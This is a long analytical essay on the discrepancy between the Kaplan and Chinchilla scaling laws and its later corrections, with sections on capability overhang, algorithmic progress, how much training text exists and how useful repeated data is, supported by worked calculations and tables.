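DeepMind's explanation, that Kaplan's team used one learning-rate schedule for every run, has not held up well. The schedule was too long for the experiments. It lasted 131 billion tokens, and no compute-optimal run in the reproduction went beyond 10 billion. But matching the decay to each run only moved the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57, and in the final stage Porian's team dropped the decay and got 0.497. Matching the schedule is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for equal growth. DeepMind was right that a proper decay lowers the loss, as Porian's team also found, but it does so for large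 and small models alike and so has little effect on which size is best.

This reconstruction has some limits. The share of the error that each correction explains depends partly on the order in which Porian's team applied them. The largest budget in the fit was about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the figure of 77 billion parameters is a 23,000-fold extrapolation in compute. The team also tuned its optimizer settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favored that ratio, but they checked and concluded that the effect was probably small.

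Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, independently attributed most of the discrepancy between the two results to how each team counted parameters. Kaplan's team excluded the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers, while DeepMind counted all parameters. The table is a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but in DeepMind's family of models it makes up half of the total when the rest of the network has about 10 million parameters.

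Pearce and Song worked out what this does to the exponent. If N is the number of parameters outside the table, the total is roughly

N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

For very small models the second term dominates, so the total grows only as the cube root of N. The parameter penalty in DeepMind's formula then shrinks as N^(−α/3) instead of N^(−α), where α is the exponent for parameters. This changes the exponent for the best model size from β / (α + β) to β / (α/3 + β), where β is the exponent for tokens, or from 0.51 to 0.76 with the refitted constants. Pearce and Song also simulated training curves over Kaplan's range of model sizes and fitted a power law to them. The fitted exponent was 0.74 with DeepMind's published constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, even though the simulated models followed DeepMind's law exactly.

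They then trained five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Switching from a single decay schedule to several matched ones raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, a small change in the opposite direction from the one DeepMind's explanation predicts.

The two investigations disagree somewhat about how much of the discrepancy the counting explains. Pearce and Song compared their results with Kaplan's adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian's team started from the unadjusted one and so had a larger gap to explain. Both found equal growth after correcting the errors, and both could get something like Kaplan's answer by reintroducing them. Reproducing both results supports equal growth more strongly than another measurement of 0.50 would have.

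### How firm is the ratio of 20 to 1?

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, used the standard formula to recalculate the parameter counts of the 50 models in DeepMind's table from their listed widths and layers. The results differed from DeepMind's reported counts for every model, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. Changing a 4 to a 5 in the formula's attention term reproduced 44 of the 50 reported counts. The discrepancy makes little difference to the finding, because the reported counts and both sets of recalculated counts give a compute-optimal ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, with at most a slight decline as compute grows.

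Schaeffer's team then distorted the parameter counts on purpose and refitted the formula each time:

- Multiplying every count by the same number changed the best ratio, but the ratio stayed constant across budgets.
- Adding or subtracting a fixed number, from 4 million to 40 million parameters, made the ratio drift with compute. Subtraction made larger budgets call for fewer tokens per parameter.
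- Stretching or compressing the range of sizes, so that large models counted as even larger or as less large, also made the ratio drift.
- Random noise made the estimates much less certain and pushed the ratio up.

Leaving out an embedding table subtracts from the parameter count, so the second test shows how Kaplan's mistake would affect DeepMind's data. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the main results hold despite sizable errors. That is fair for bookkeeping errors, but they reused the data points that Besiroglu's team had recovered, so their tests can't show whether a different architecture or different training text would also give 20 tokens per parameter.

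Even for DeepMind's models, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters is uncertain at large scale. Besiroglu's refit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, only 19 of which came with analysis code, and ran many of their own fits. Above 10²² FLOP, the fitted optimum was below 18 tokens per parameter when they kept only runs with 18 or fewer, and above 22 when they kept only runs with 22 or more, so a team's estimate can depend on which ratios it chose to test.

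*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical reason for this. If a lab trains every model on 20 tokens per parameter, the parameter penalty and the token penalty shrink together as models grow. If their exponents are nearly equal, as they seem to be, no amount of such data can show how much each penalty contributes to the loss. The fit looks excellent at that ratio but may be badly wrong at others. Kricheli's team examined 24 published experimental designs, and 13 failed their test for enough variety in the ratio. DeepMind's passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. This counts in favor of the original study, and is a reason not to treat every later scaling law as confirmation of it.

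DeepMind's IsoFLOP method relies on an easily overlooked assumption that the loss curve at each compute budget is a parabola. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu et al., 2026) showed that the true curve is lopsided unless the exponents for parameters and tokens are equal, so the parabola's lowest point falls slightly to one side of the real optimum. On noise-free data simulated from DeepMind's published formula, the method correctly estimates how fast the optimal number of tokens grows with compute, but underestimates the number itself by up to 5%. The errors are larger when the model sizes tested aren't centered on the optimum. If those sizes drift further off-center as budgets rise, the estimated growth rate is wrong too.

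Czech's team tested this on data from Meta's Llama 3. The parabolas gave a best token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the full formula did. With compute fixed, more tokens means proportionally fewer parameters, so the two methods disagree about the ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of about 2.6 on the same runs. The resulting waste was only 6.5% of the training compute, or about $1.4 million. On the Chinchilla data, the same comparison gave a waste of 37.9%, which fell to 12.5% after the team filtered out badly placed curves.

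The Llama 3 result shows that moderate errors in the ratio waste little compute, which makes the ratio hard to measure. By the refitted formula, doubling or halving it at Chinchilla's budget wastes only about 4% of the compute, so experiments have to detect tiny differences in loss to tell a ratio of 15 from one of 30.

The best ratio may also really differ from one model to another. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general features of how language models learn fix both exponents at about one third. Equal growth follows from this. The ratio, however, depends on the coefficients:

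D / N = (c_D / c_N)³

Here c_D and c_N are the sizes of the token penalty and the parameter penalty, which vary with the data and the architecture. Because of the cube, a change in the training text that raises c_D by 10% raises the best ratio by 33%. Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis that needs more testing, but the refitted exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 are close to what they predict.

The evidence on data quality is mixed. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that better text calls for fewer tokens per parameter, and they found a model-size exponent of 0.578 on the OpenWebText2 dataset. Porian's team got 0.518 on the same dataset. They suspect that DeepSeek trained on the text more than once, which would make extra training look less useful than it is. The MiniCPM team found a higher optimal ratio of tokens to parameters than DeepMind had and attributed this to improvements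 in model design. Porian's models had most of those improvements, but their results were still close to DeepMind's law.

The unit is also open to question, since the amount of text in a token depends on the vocabulary. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* tests whether tokens or bytes are the better measure by fitting the optimal amount of training text as a function of both compute and bytes per token. If bytes are better, the figure of 20 tokens per parameter partly reflects how DeepMind split its text into tokens.

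Mixture-of-experts models may also break the rule of equal growth. For one such model, trained on several kinds of data at once, the exponents Czech's team quote imply that the best model size grows as C^0.66, so ten times the compute would call for 4.5 times the parameters and only 2.2 times the tokens. But a conventional model trained on audio and text also had unequal exponents, so the cause may be the mixture of data rather than the mixture-of-experts design.

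Of DeepMind's three claims, the best supported is that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, at least for conventional models trained on text they have not seen before. The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter is a reasonable default for models and data like DeepMind's, accurate to within a factor of about two, but other labs can't assume it applies to theirs. The published constants in DeepMind's loss formula are wrong, and anyone who needs the formula should use the refitted ones.

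## Did labs already have the computing power for much stronger models?

DeepMind trained Chinchilla on the same compute budget as Gopher, so it could have built the better model the first time. That missed improvement was a capability overhang, meaning performance that existing resources could already produce but nobody had yet achieved.

Writers on AI risk use several similar terms, not always consistently. *Hardware overhang*, by AI Impacts, uses the phrase for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody writes the software. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* describes a situation closer to the Chinchilla case, in which new algorithms make far better use of existing computing power. This can happen if the earlier algorithms were suboptimal. *Taboo “compute overhang”* recommends avoiding such terms or defining them every time, after its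 author asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers.

The safety argument starts from the idea that hardware trends give early warning of AI progress. A much larger training run normally needs more chips or more time on them, so someone who follows chip supply and spending can guess roughly when the next big improvement will come. But a lab can use a better training recipe in its next run without new chips, so the improvement arrives all at once, with no warning from hardware trends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks how much better it is to get two years' worth of progress gradually over two years than all at once at the end. The answer depends partly on whether society can use the intermediate systems to adapt, and on how much those systems help with alignment research.

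The more compute a new training recipe saves, the more worrying this is. Saving 5% hardly matters, but saving 99% would make hardware trends useless as a warning of much stronger models.

### What PaLM's budget could have bought

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow under the old method to match the new one. Google's PaLM is a good test case, since Google probably trained it before the new scaling law was available. It has 540 billion parameters, and Google trained it on about 780 billion tokens, which comes to 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (Hoffmann and colleagues give 768 billion tokens, which makes almost no difference.)

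With the constants that Besiroglu's team refitted, DeepMind's formula predicts a loss for PaLM of

L = 1.817 + 0.040 + 0.093 = 1.950

The first term is irreducible, so PaLM's avoidable loss is 0.133, and most of that comes from the shortage of training tokens. The cheapest model with the same loss divides the 0.133 differently. At the optimum, α times the parameter penalty equals β times the token penalty, so the parameter penalty should be β / (α + β) of the total, or 51%. That makes it 0.068 and leaves 0.065 for the token penalty. Solving for the model gives

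N = (482.01 / 0.068)^(1/0.3478) ≈ 116 billion parameters

D = (2085.43 / 0.065)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

Training that model takes 1.46 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 58% of what Google used. The compute-equivalent gain is 2.53 / 1.46 ≈ 1.7.

The constants printed in DeepMind's paper give a very different answer. They imply that a model with 35 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens would match PaLM using 7.0 × 10²³ FLOP, 3.6 times less compute than PaLM used. Rounding explains some of the exaggeration, because the unrounded constants give a factor of 2.9.

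The same calculation for the other large models of the period gives:

| Model | Gain, printed constants | Gain, refitted constants | Compute saved, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 39% |
| Gopher | 3.9 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 6.3 | 2.9 | 66% |
| PaLM | 3.6 | 1.7 | 42% |

PaLM was the largest training run of the four but has one of the smallest gains, because Google trained it on more than twice as much text as any of the others.

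Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, estimated that Google could have saved 74.9% of PaLM's budget, or about $9 million out of $12 million. Nardo used the printed constants, the only ones available in 2022, and entered 585 billion tokens for PaLM, a quarter fewer than Google used. Both choices overstate the waste. The refitted estimate is 42%, or about $5 million of the $12 million.

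A similar correction took place on LessWrong. *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* (2023) put Chinchilla's gain at a factor of four or more, admittedly by "eyeballing it". A commenter later checked and got between 1.6 and 2 for models of that time, using a scaling law that corrected DeepMind's fitting mistake. These figures are close to the 1.7 for PaLM, but they aren't independent evidence for it, because both depend on the same correction to the same experiments.

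The compute used to train notable models has been growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, compute budgets grow by a factor of 1.7 in just under five months, and by Megatron-Turing's factor of 2.9 in about nine months.

Labs could also have used the same amount of compute to train a better model. With the refitted constants, the formula predicts that the best use of PaLM's compute was a model with about 154 billion parameters trained on 2.7 trillion tokens, which would have had a loss of 1.938 instead of 1.950. That difference is about half of what the formula predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla. Chinchilla scored nearly eight points higher than Gopher on MMLU, though partly because of better engineering, so a small drop in loss can still noticeably improve what a model can do. Labs had the computing power for noticeably stronger models in early 2022, but the corrected numbers make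 it hard to argue that those models would have been much stronger.

### Why the gain grows with scale

A lab that followed Kaplan's recipe exactly would have fallen further behind one that followed DeepMind's as compute budgets grew. Under Kaplan's recipe, the number of training tokens, D, grows as C^0.27, where C is training compute. The token penalty in the refitted formula is proportional to 1 / D^0.366, so it shrinks only as C^(−0.10). Under DeepMind's recipe, the token and model-size penalties both shrink as C^(−0.18).

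At large budgets, the token penalty makes up nearly all of the avoidable loss of a Kaplan-style model. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about 20% of the avoidable loss under Kaplan's recipe and 34% under DeepMind's. A lab using DeepMind's recipe therefore gets further ahead with each increase, and a lab using Kaplan's needs an ever larger multiple of its compute to catch up.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, worked this out exactly by treating DeepMind's formula as the truth and asking what a lab would lose by dividing its budget as Kaplan recommended. They used the printed constants. The table repeats their calculation at four budgets and adds the result with the refitted ones:

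| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan's split | Gain, printed constants | Gain, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 270 million parameters, 6.2 billion tokens | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 × 10²¹ | 17 billion parameters, 29 billion tokens | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁴ (PaLM's budget) | 2.3 trillion parameters, 180 billion tokens | 26 | 11 |

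At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two recipes recommend almost the same model, so a lab would lose almost nothing by using the wrong one. Below that budget they diverge again, this time because Kaplan's models are too small. Because the gap between the recipes narrows and then widens as compute grows, Gundlach and colleagues describe the change as scale-dependent rather than a simple change of exponent. At very large budgets, the gain in their formula grows roughly as C^0.51, so it roughly triples with every tenfold increase in compute.

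The last row is hypothetical. Google did not train a 2.3-trillion-parameter model on 180 billion tokens, and as far as the public record shows, nobody else did either. Nardo compared 45 language models from 2018 to 2022 with both recipes and found that their sizes followed a path between the two. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear which recipe many developers were using. The last row also depends heavily on how one converts Kaplan's formula. Hoffmann's team read it as recommending smaller models, and that reading would roughly halve both gains. The row is best read as an estimate of how large the overhang would have become if labs had kept following Kaplan's exponents and nobody had checked them.

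### Chinchilla among other improvements

Two research projects have tried to measure how much computing power all improvements in training methods have saved since the early 2010s, and both give a separate figure for Chinchilla.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected the test scores, sizes and training data of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 for *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They fitted a version of DeepMind's formula in which each year of progress makes a parameter or a token count for more, and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Between 2014 and 2023, that is a reduction of about 22,000 times. The uncertainty is large. In the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, the 90% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 2 to 22 months, and no pair of models in the data shows a saving close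 to that large.

Their figure for Chinchilla comes from a separate calculation. For each budget, they found the lowest loss possible under Kaplan's law, then the compute needed to reach that loss under DeepMind's. In the first version, from March 2024, the gain was 1.75 for models on the scale of GPT-2 and 4 for models on the scale of PaLM. In the NeurIPS version, the gains were 1.25 and 1.6. The drop is about what one would expect from switching to the refitted constants. Two of the same researchers, Besiroglu and Erdil, had helped write the paper that published those constants between the two versions.

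Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary for general readers, credits Chinchilla with 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress, which corresponds to a twofold to fourfold gain in compute efficiency. A 1.6-fold gain corresponds to about five and a half months.

Gundlach's team took the opposite approach and tried to build the total up from individual improvements. They trained small models with and without particular innovations, and extrapolated to a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023. They could account for a factor of 3,360, divided as follows:

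- The switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one token at a time, to Transformers gave a factor of 352.
- The switch from Kaplan's proportions to DeepMind's gave 3.7.
- Everything else they counted gave 2.6.

These factors multiply, so the fairest way to compare them is by doublings of efficiency:

| | Ho and colleagues (NeurIPS version) | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
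| All improvements | 22,000 (14.4 doublings) | 3,360 (11.7 doublings) |
| Transformer | 9.6 (3.3 doublings) | 352 (8.5 doublings) |
| Chinchilla | 1.6 (0.7 doublings) | 3.7 (1.9 doublings) |
| Chinchilla's share of the doublings | 5% | 16% |

The 3.7 comes from the third row of the previous table, so it has the same problem as the other results from the printed constants. With the refitted constants, it falls to 2.4 and Chinchilla's share falls to about 11%. The total stays at 3,360 because Gundlach's team measured Transformers with the right proportions, then used the formula to work out how much worse they would have been with Kaplan's. A smaller gain for Chinchilla therefore means a larger one for the Transformer.

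The 3.7 figure also applies to a lab that followed Kaplan exactly, and nobody measured it in an experiment. The rest of the accounting is uncertain too, because the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and changing the measured difference between Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% moves the total anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. Still, on either account, Chinchilla was a real improvement but a much smaller one than the Transformer.

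It matters more for the overhang argument that much of the progress depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a very small budget, a decade of improvements might have made training only 20 times more efficient. The two largest improvements they identify help mainly in big training runs. If that is generally true, the gain from better training methods depends on how much hardware is used, and hardware trends give more warning of stronger models than the overhang argument assumes.

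Eight-month halving times can also mislead for this reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that a lab that adopts Transformers once and then only adds compute will seem to make algorithmic progress every year, because the advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. Switching from Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's has the same effect.

### Are there more mistakes like this one?

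Once a lab trains in the right proportions, it can't gain from the correction again. One commenter under *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* objected that Chinchilla was a one-time boost and shouldn't be expected to recur. Another replied, "Every algorithmic improvement is a one-time boost." Both are right. Progress can continue for a long time through one-time gains if labs keep finding new ones, so the disagreement is about how many are left.

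Labs can gain little more by improving the balance between model size and training data, since a lab that misses the best ratio by a factor of two wastes only about 4% of its compute. Any further large gain would have to come from another source.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* presents Chinchilla as an exception. On this view, researchers always tune their models' settings and had them roughly right all along, apart from this one mistake. The post suggests that the mistake lasted until 2022 because it made little difference until training runs became huge, and because exposing it took many expensive runs. Gundlach's experiments fit this picture fairly well. They tested changes to activation functions, position encodings, normalization, learning-rate schedules and optimizers, and most gave gains of less than a factor of two. The combined gain was much smaller than the product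 of the individual ones. That is what one would expect if the ordinary settings were already close to the best available.

However, experiments on small models are a poor way to find mistakes of this kind. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, Kaplan's recipe and DeepMind's give the same model, so even careful experiments at that scale would not have revealed the mistake. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse but large ones better, and a lab would discard such methods after its first small test. Nardo points out that a mistaken scaling law also discourages the experiments that would refute it, as Kaplan's did for two years.

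Such a mistake can stay hidden for only so long, because it becomes easier to detect as larger training runs make it more wasteful. At 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the largest budget in DeepMind's IsoFLOP experiments, a lab that strictly followed Kaplan would already have been losing a factor of about two in compute. A commenter under *Revisiting algorithmic progress* described the work behind the Chinchilla laws as mostly running small experiments. They were small compared with Gopher, but there were over 400 of them, and few organizations could have afforded that in 2021.

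Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that growing compute keeps opening up improvements that were invisible or useless before. A scale-dependent improvement also has more effect the later someone finds it. The revised estimate of Chinchilla's gain, for example, is a factor of 1.25 at GPT-2's scale and 1.6 at PaLM's. Forethought's other example is the mixture-of-experts design, which Gundlach's team counted as a constant factor of two. Two other papers Forethought cites put the gain at factors of 7 and 20, rising with compute. If those estimates are right, labs had yet to fully exploit at least one improvement larger than Chinchilla, though it was an invention and not the correction of a mistake.

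Nardo argued that if an already impressive system turns out to have a flaw, forecasts of its future performance should go up. Matt Goldenberg replied that discovering one large gain shows such gains are possible but also leaves "one less large increase" to find, so whether forecasts should go up or down depends on what one believed before.

A simple calculation supports Goldenberg's point. Someone who was certain that the field contained exactly three such mistakes should expect two more now that one has been found. Someone else might have thought the field was equally likely to be careful, with one mistake, or careless, with ten, for an average of 5.5. Suppose each mistake had a 10% chance of coming to light by 2022, and exactly one did. This is about four times as likely in a careless field as in a careful one, so the second person should now expect about seven more.

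Chinchilla alone is only modest evidence that the field is careless. Several leading labs relied on the same wrong extrapolation for two years, at a cost of millions of dollars. But one of those labs found the error with experiments much smaller than its flagship model, before the error had raised costs by more than a factor of two or three.

The answer matters for proposals to limit AI development by capping the size of training runs. If training methods keep improving at every scale, a fixed cap becomes weaker each year because labs can do more with the permitted compute. One proposal that Forethought discusses would set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. To keep the cap effective, the proposal would also restrict research on algorithms, which it acknowledges is controversial. Forethought replies that if most improvements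 help only in larger runs, the cap would stay effective for longer and there would be less need to restrict research. It also follows that a policy that lets compute grow while trying to hold back algorithms would probably fail, since bigger runs make the missing improvements easier to notice.

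## Did it mean that AI would run out of training text?

A lab that adopted DeepMind's ratio of training text to model size got a better model from the same computing power, but needed much more text. In *chinchilla's wild implications*, a widely read LessWrong essay from July 2022, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked where this text would come from.

### nostalgebraist's calculation

The essay starts from DeepMind's published formula, in which the penalty for Gopher's limited size is only 0.052 and the penalty for its limited data is 0.251. Making Gopher bigger could never lower its loss by more than 0.052, while training it on more text could lower it by almost five times as much. For PaLM, the penalties are 0.042 and 0.192. nostalgebraist concluded that data was now the main constraint on language models, and that if enough text could be found, there was no reason to build models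 with 500 billion parameters, let alone a trillion.

By the same formula, the best use of PaLM's compute was a model of about 63 billion parameters trained on 6.7 trillion tokens. Google had trained PaLM on 780 billion. nostalgebraist went through the datasets that labs had described in their papers to see whether 6.7 trillion tokens existed. This was hard to settle because labs rarely explained whether they had collected everything they could find or had stopped when they had enough. DeepMind's MassiveText, one of the largest datasets, held 2.35 trillion tokens. A generous count of all the known text came to about 3.2 trillion, less than half of what a model with PaLM's compute seemed to need. Specialized text such as computer code looked even scarcer.

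Some readers who worried about AI risk took the prospect of a text shortage as good news. The supply of human writing grows slowly, however many chips a lab buys. A shortage would hold back every lab at once, without a treaty or regulator, and give safety researchers more time to work. But if chips kept accumulating while text ran short, any method of learning more from each token would suddenly put the idle computing power to use, creating another capability overhang, perhaps a larger one than Chinchilla's.

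### Redoing the sums

The figure of 6.7 trillion tokens depends on the printed constants, which overstate the value of extra text. At 20 tokens per parameter, PaLM's budget calls for

N = √(2.53 × 10²⁴ / 120) ≈ 145 billion parameters

D = 20 × N ≈ 2.9 trillion tokens

The refitted constants give 2.7 trillion. Both numbers are below the 3.2 trillion tokens that nostalgebraist counted, so by the essay's count there was enough text for a compute-optimal run at PaLM's scale. A shortage was close, though, because 3.2 trillion tokens are enough for a run only about 1.2 times that size.

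nostalgebraist also drew a more striking conclusion from the formula, that no model trained on Gopher's data could match Chinchilla, however large it was. The printed constants are too heavily rounded to settle this. With the refitted constants, the loss of an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens is

L = 1.817 + 0 + 0.132 = 1.949

and Chinchilla's is 1.974, so the infinite model wins clearly. Solving for the size at which the two are equal gives about 2.2 trillion parameters. Training that model on Gopher's data would take 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly seven times what Chinchilla took. The claim fails as a statement about what is possible, but size is still a very expensive substitute for text.

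Under the corrected formula, a shortage of text also harms model performance less. If a lab had unlimited compute but only 3.2 trillion tokens, its best possible model would have a loss 0.129 above the irreducible loss with the printed constants, and 0.056 above it with the refitted ones. Text was still scarcer than compute in 2022, but by a smaller margin than the essay suggested.

### How much text is there?

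*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) gave a more systematic estimate three months after the essay. The researchers, most of them at Epoch AI, put the stock of high-quality text, such as books, news, scientific papers and well-filtered web pages, at between 4.6 and 17 trillion words. Training sets were growing by about half every year and the stock far more slowly, so they thought labs would probably use up the high-quality text before 2026. They expected lower-quality text to last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

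In a 2024 version of the paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues moved the date later. They estimated how many pages Google indexes, multiplied by the average amount of text on a page, and got about 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web. After discounting for poor and duplicated text and allowing for some repetition in training, they put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. On current trends, labs would reach datasets of about that size between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate.

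The estimate of the stock rose thirtyfold in two years largely because of new research findings, not because that much more text had been written. Researchers had learned that carefully filtered web text can train a model better than a hand-picked collection of books and papers, and the web is far larger than any such collection. Epoch AI estimated that this increased the usable text about fivefold. New evidence that models can learn from repeated text raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five.

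A rough calculation reproduces the 2028 date. Training compute had been growing 4.1-fold a year, and compute-optimal data grows as the square root of compute, so demand for data doubles annually. The compute-optimal amount for PaLM, in April 2022, was 2.9 trillion tokens. Doubling every year from there, demand reaches the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens in about six and a half years, in late 2028. Because demand grows so fast, even a large error in the estimated stock shifts the date only a little. For example, a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens would last less than two years longer.

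The forecast depends more on what labs do. If they trained models on much more text than is compute-optimal, as they often do to get a small model that is cheap to run, the text would run out sooner. Villalobos's team estimated that it would run out in 2027 with modest overtraining and in 2025 with extreme overtraining.

Training sets have grown well beyond the essay's count. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from a small AI company, lists the compute and training tokens of four recent models whose parameters anyone can download. The last column applies the rule of 20 tokens per parameter to the same compute.

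| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens used | Tokens at 20 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.55 × 10²⁴ | 32 trillion | 2.9 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 2.95 × 10²⁴ | 15.5 trillion | 3.1 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.60 × 10²⁴ | 20 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.67 × 10²⁴ | 33 trillion | 5.7 trillion |

DeepSeek trained V4 Flash with almost exactly as much compute as PaLM, but on 41 times as much text, which is ten times what nostalgebraist thought existed. These counts include repeated passages and may include text that other models wrote, so 32 trillion training tokens aren't necessarily 32 trillion tokens of human writing. All four models are also mixture-of-experts models, to which the rule may not apply exactly. Still, DeepSeek evidently had more text than it needed to get the lowest loss for V4 Flash's compute budget, and used some of that compute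 to make the model cheaper to run.

Raw text is plentiful compared with these figures. *DataComp-LM* (2024) extracted 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, but kept under 4 trillion in its filtered training set. Much of the rest is spam, boilerplate and duplicates, so how much text a lab can use depends heavily on how strictly it filters.

Choosing training text more carefully has made training much more efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took the best public training recipe and the best public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, while better model design cut it 3.7-fold. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a lab could use either without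 the other. The 2019 dataset held only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages linked on Reddit, and its successors were larger and better filtered.

Patel and Han warn that filtering training text may help large models less than small ones. Low-quality text takes up some of a small model's limited capacity, whereas a large model can absorb it without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text to train on, so a lab that wants a long training run must repeat what remains dozens of times. They think this repetition can be worse than using a larger, messier dataset.

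Website owners have meanwhile been restricting access to some of their text. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the instructions that sites give to automated crawlers. In a single year, the share of text in the C4 dataset that was completely off limits rose to more than 5%. Among the most actively maintained sources, which tend to be the most useful, it was over 28%. Crawlers can ignore these instructions, and labs can pay for licenses, so the figures are a better measure of owners' reluctance to share text than of how much text labs can obtain.

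### Repeating the same text

nostalgebraist's sums assumed that a model should read each passage once. In 2022 there was some evidence for this. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, had shown in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* that a little repetition can do surprising harm. They took 0.1% of the training data and repeated it 100 times, so that it made up a tenth of everything the model read. This made a model with 800 million parameters perform only as well as one with 400 million. But they had repeated a tiny part of the data very often, and a lab that is short of text would go through all of it a few more times.

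Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) trained Meta's *Galactica* on about four passes through 106 billion tokens of scientific text, and its loss on unseen text kept falling. nostalgebraist later conceded that repetition was less of a problem than the essay had assumed.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how useful repeated text is for training. They trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, and varied how much of the text was unique. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens of unique text, and an identical model four times on the same 44 billion tokens. The second model's final loss was only 0.5% higher.

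They then modified DeepMind's formula, replacing the number of training tokens with an effective number:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repetitions after the first reading, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. When R is small, D′ is close to the total number of tokens, so repeated text is nearly as good as new. As R grows, each extra reading adds less, and the exponential eventually shrinks to nothing. The formula gives:

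| Times the model reads the text | Worth this many times the unique text | Value compared with all-new text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 66% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 38% |
| No limit | 16.4 | – |

This would have solved the problem the essay described, even using the essay's own figures, because a lab with 3.2 trillion tokens could get the equivalent of 6.7 trillion by training on them slightly more than twice.

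Muennighoff and colleagues found that when text is scarce, extra parameters lose their value faster than extra passes over the same text. A lab with compute to spare should therefore train a somewhat smaller model for more passes than DeepMind's rule suggests. They also found that Python code could replace half of the ordinary text in the training set without hurting performance on language tasks.

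The limit of about 16 times comes from one way of training, and later researchers have found ways past it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), at Stanford, studied how a lab should train a model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used only 200 million tokens. The usual response, a bigger model and more passes, eventually made the model worse at predicting new text because it memorized the training text. They fixed this with a much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters toward zero during training and discourages memorization. The best value was 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss fell steadily as they added parameters.

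Next they trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. They extrapolated that one very large model could not do as well as this ensemble. With all their changes combined, they reached a loss that the standard method would need 5.2 times as much text to match. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but they could train a single model an eighth of its size to imitate it and keep 83% of the benefit.

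Changing the type of model may also help. Ordinary language models predict text from left to right, so each pass over the same text repeats the same prediction tasks. A diffusion model learns to fill in words hidden at random, with different words hidden on each pass. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that left-to-right models did better when compute was limited, but diffusion models overtook them after many passes over the same text and kept improving for much longer.

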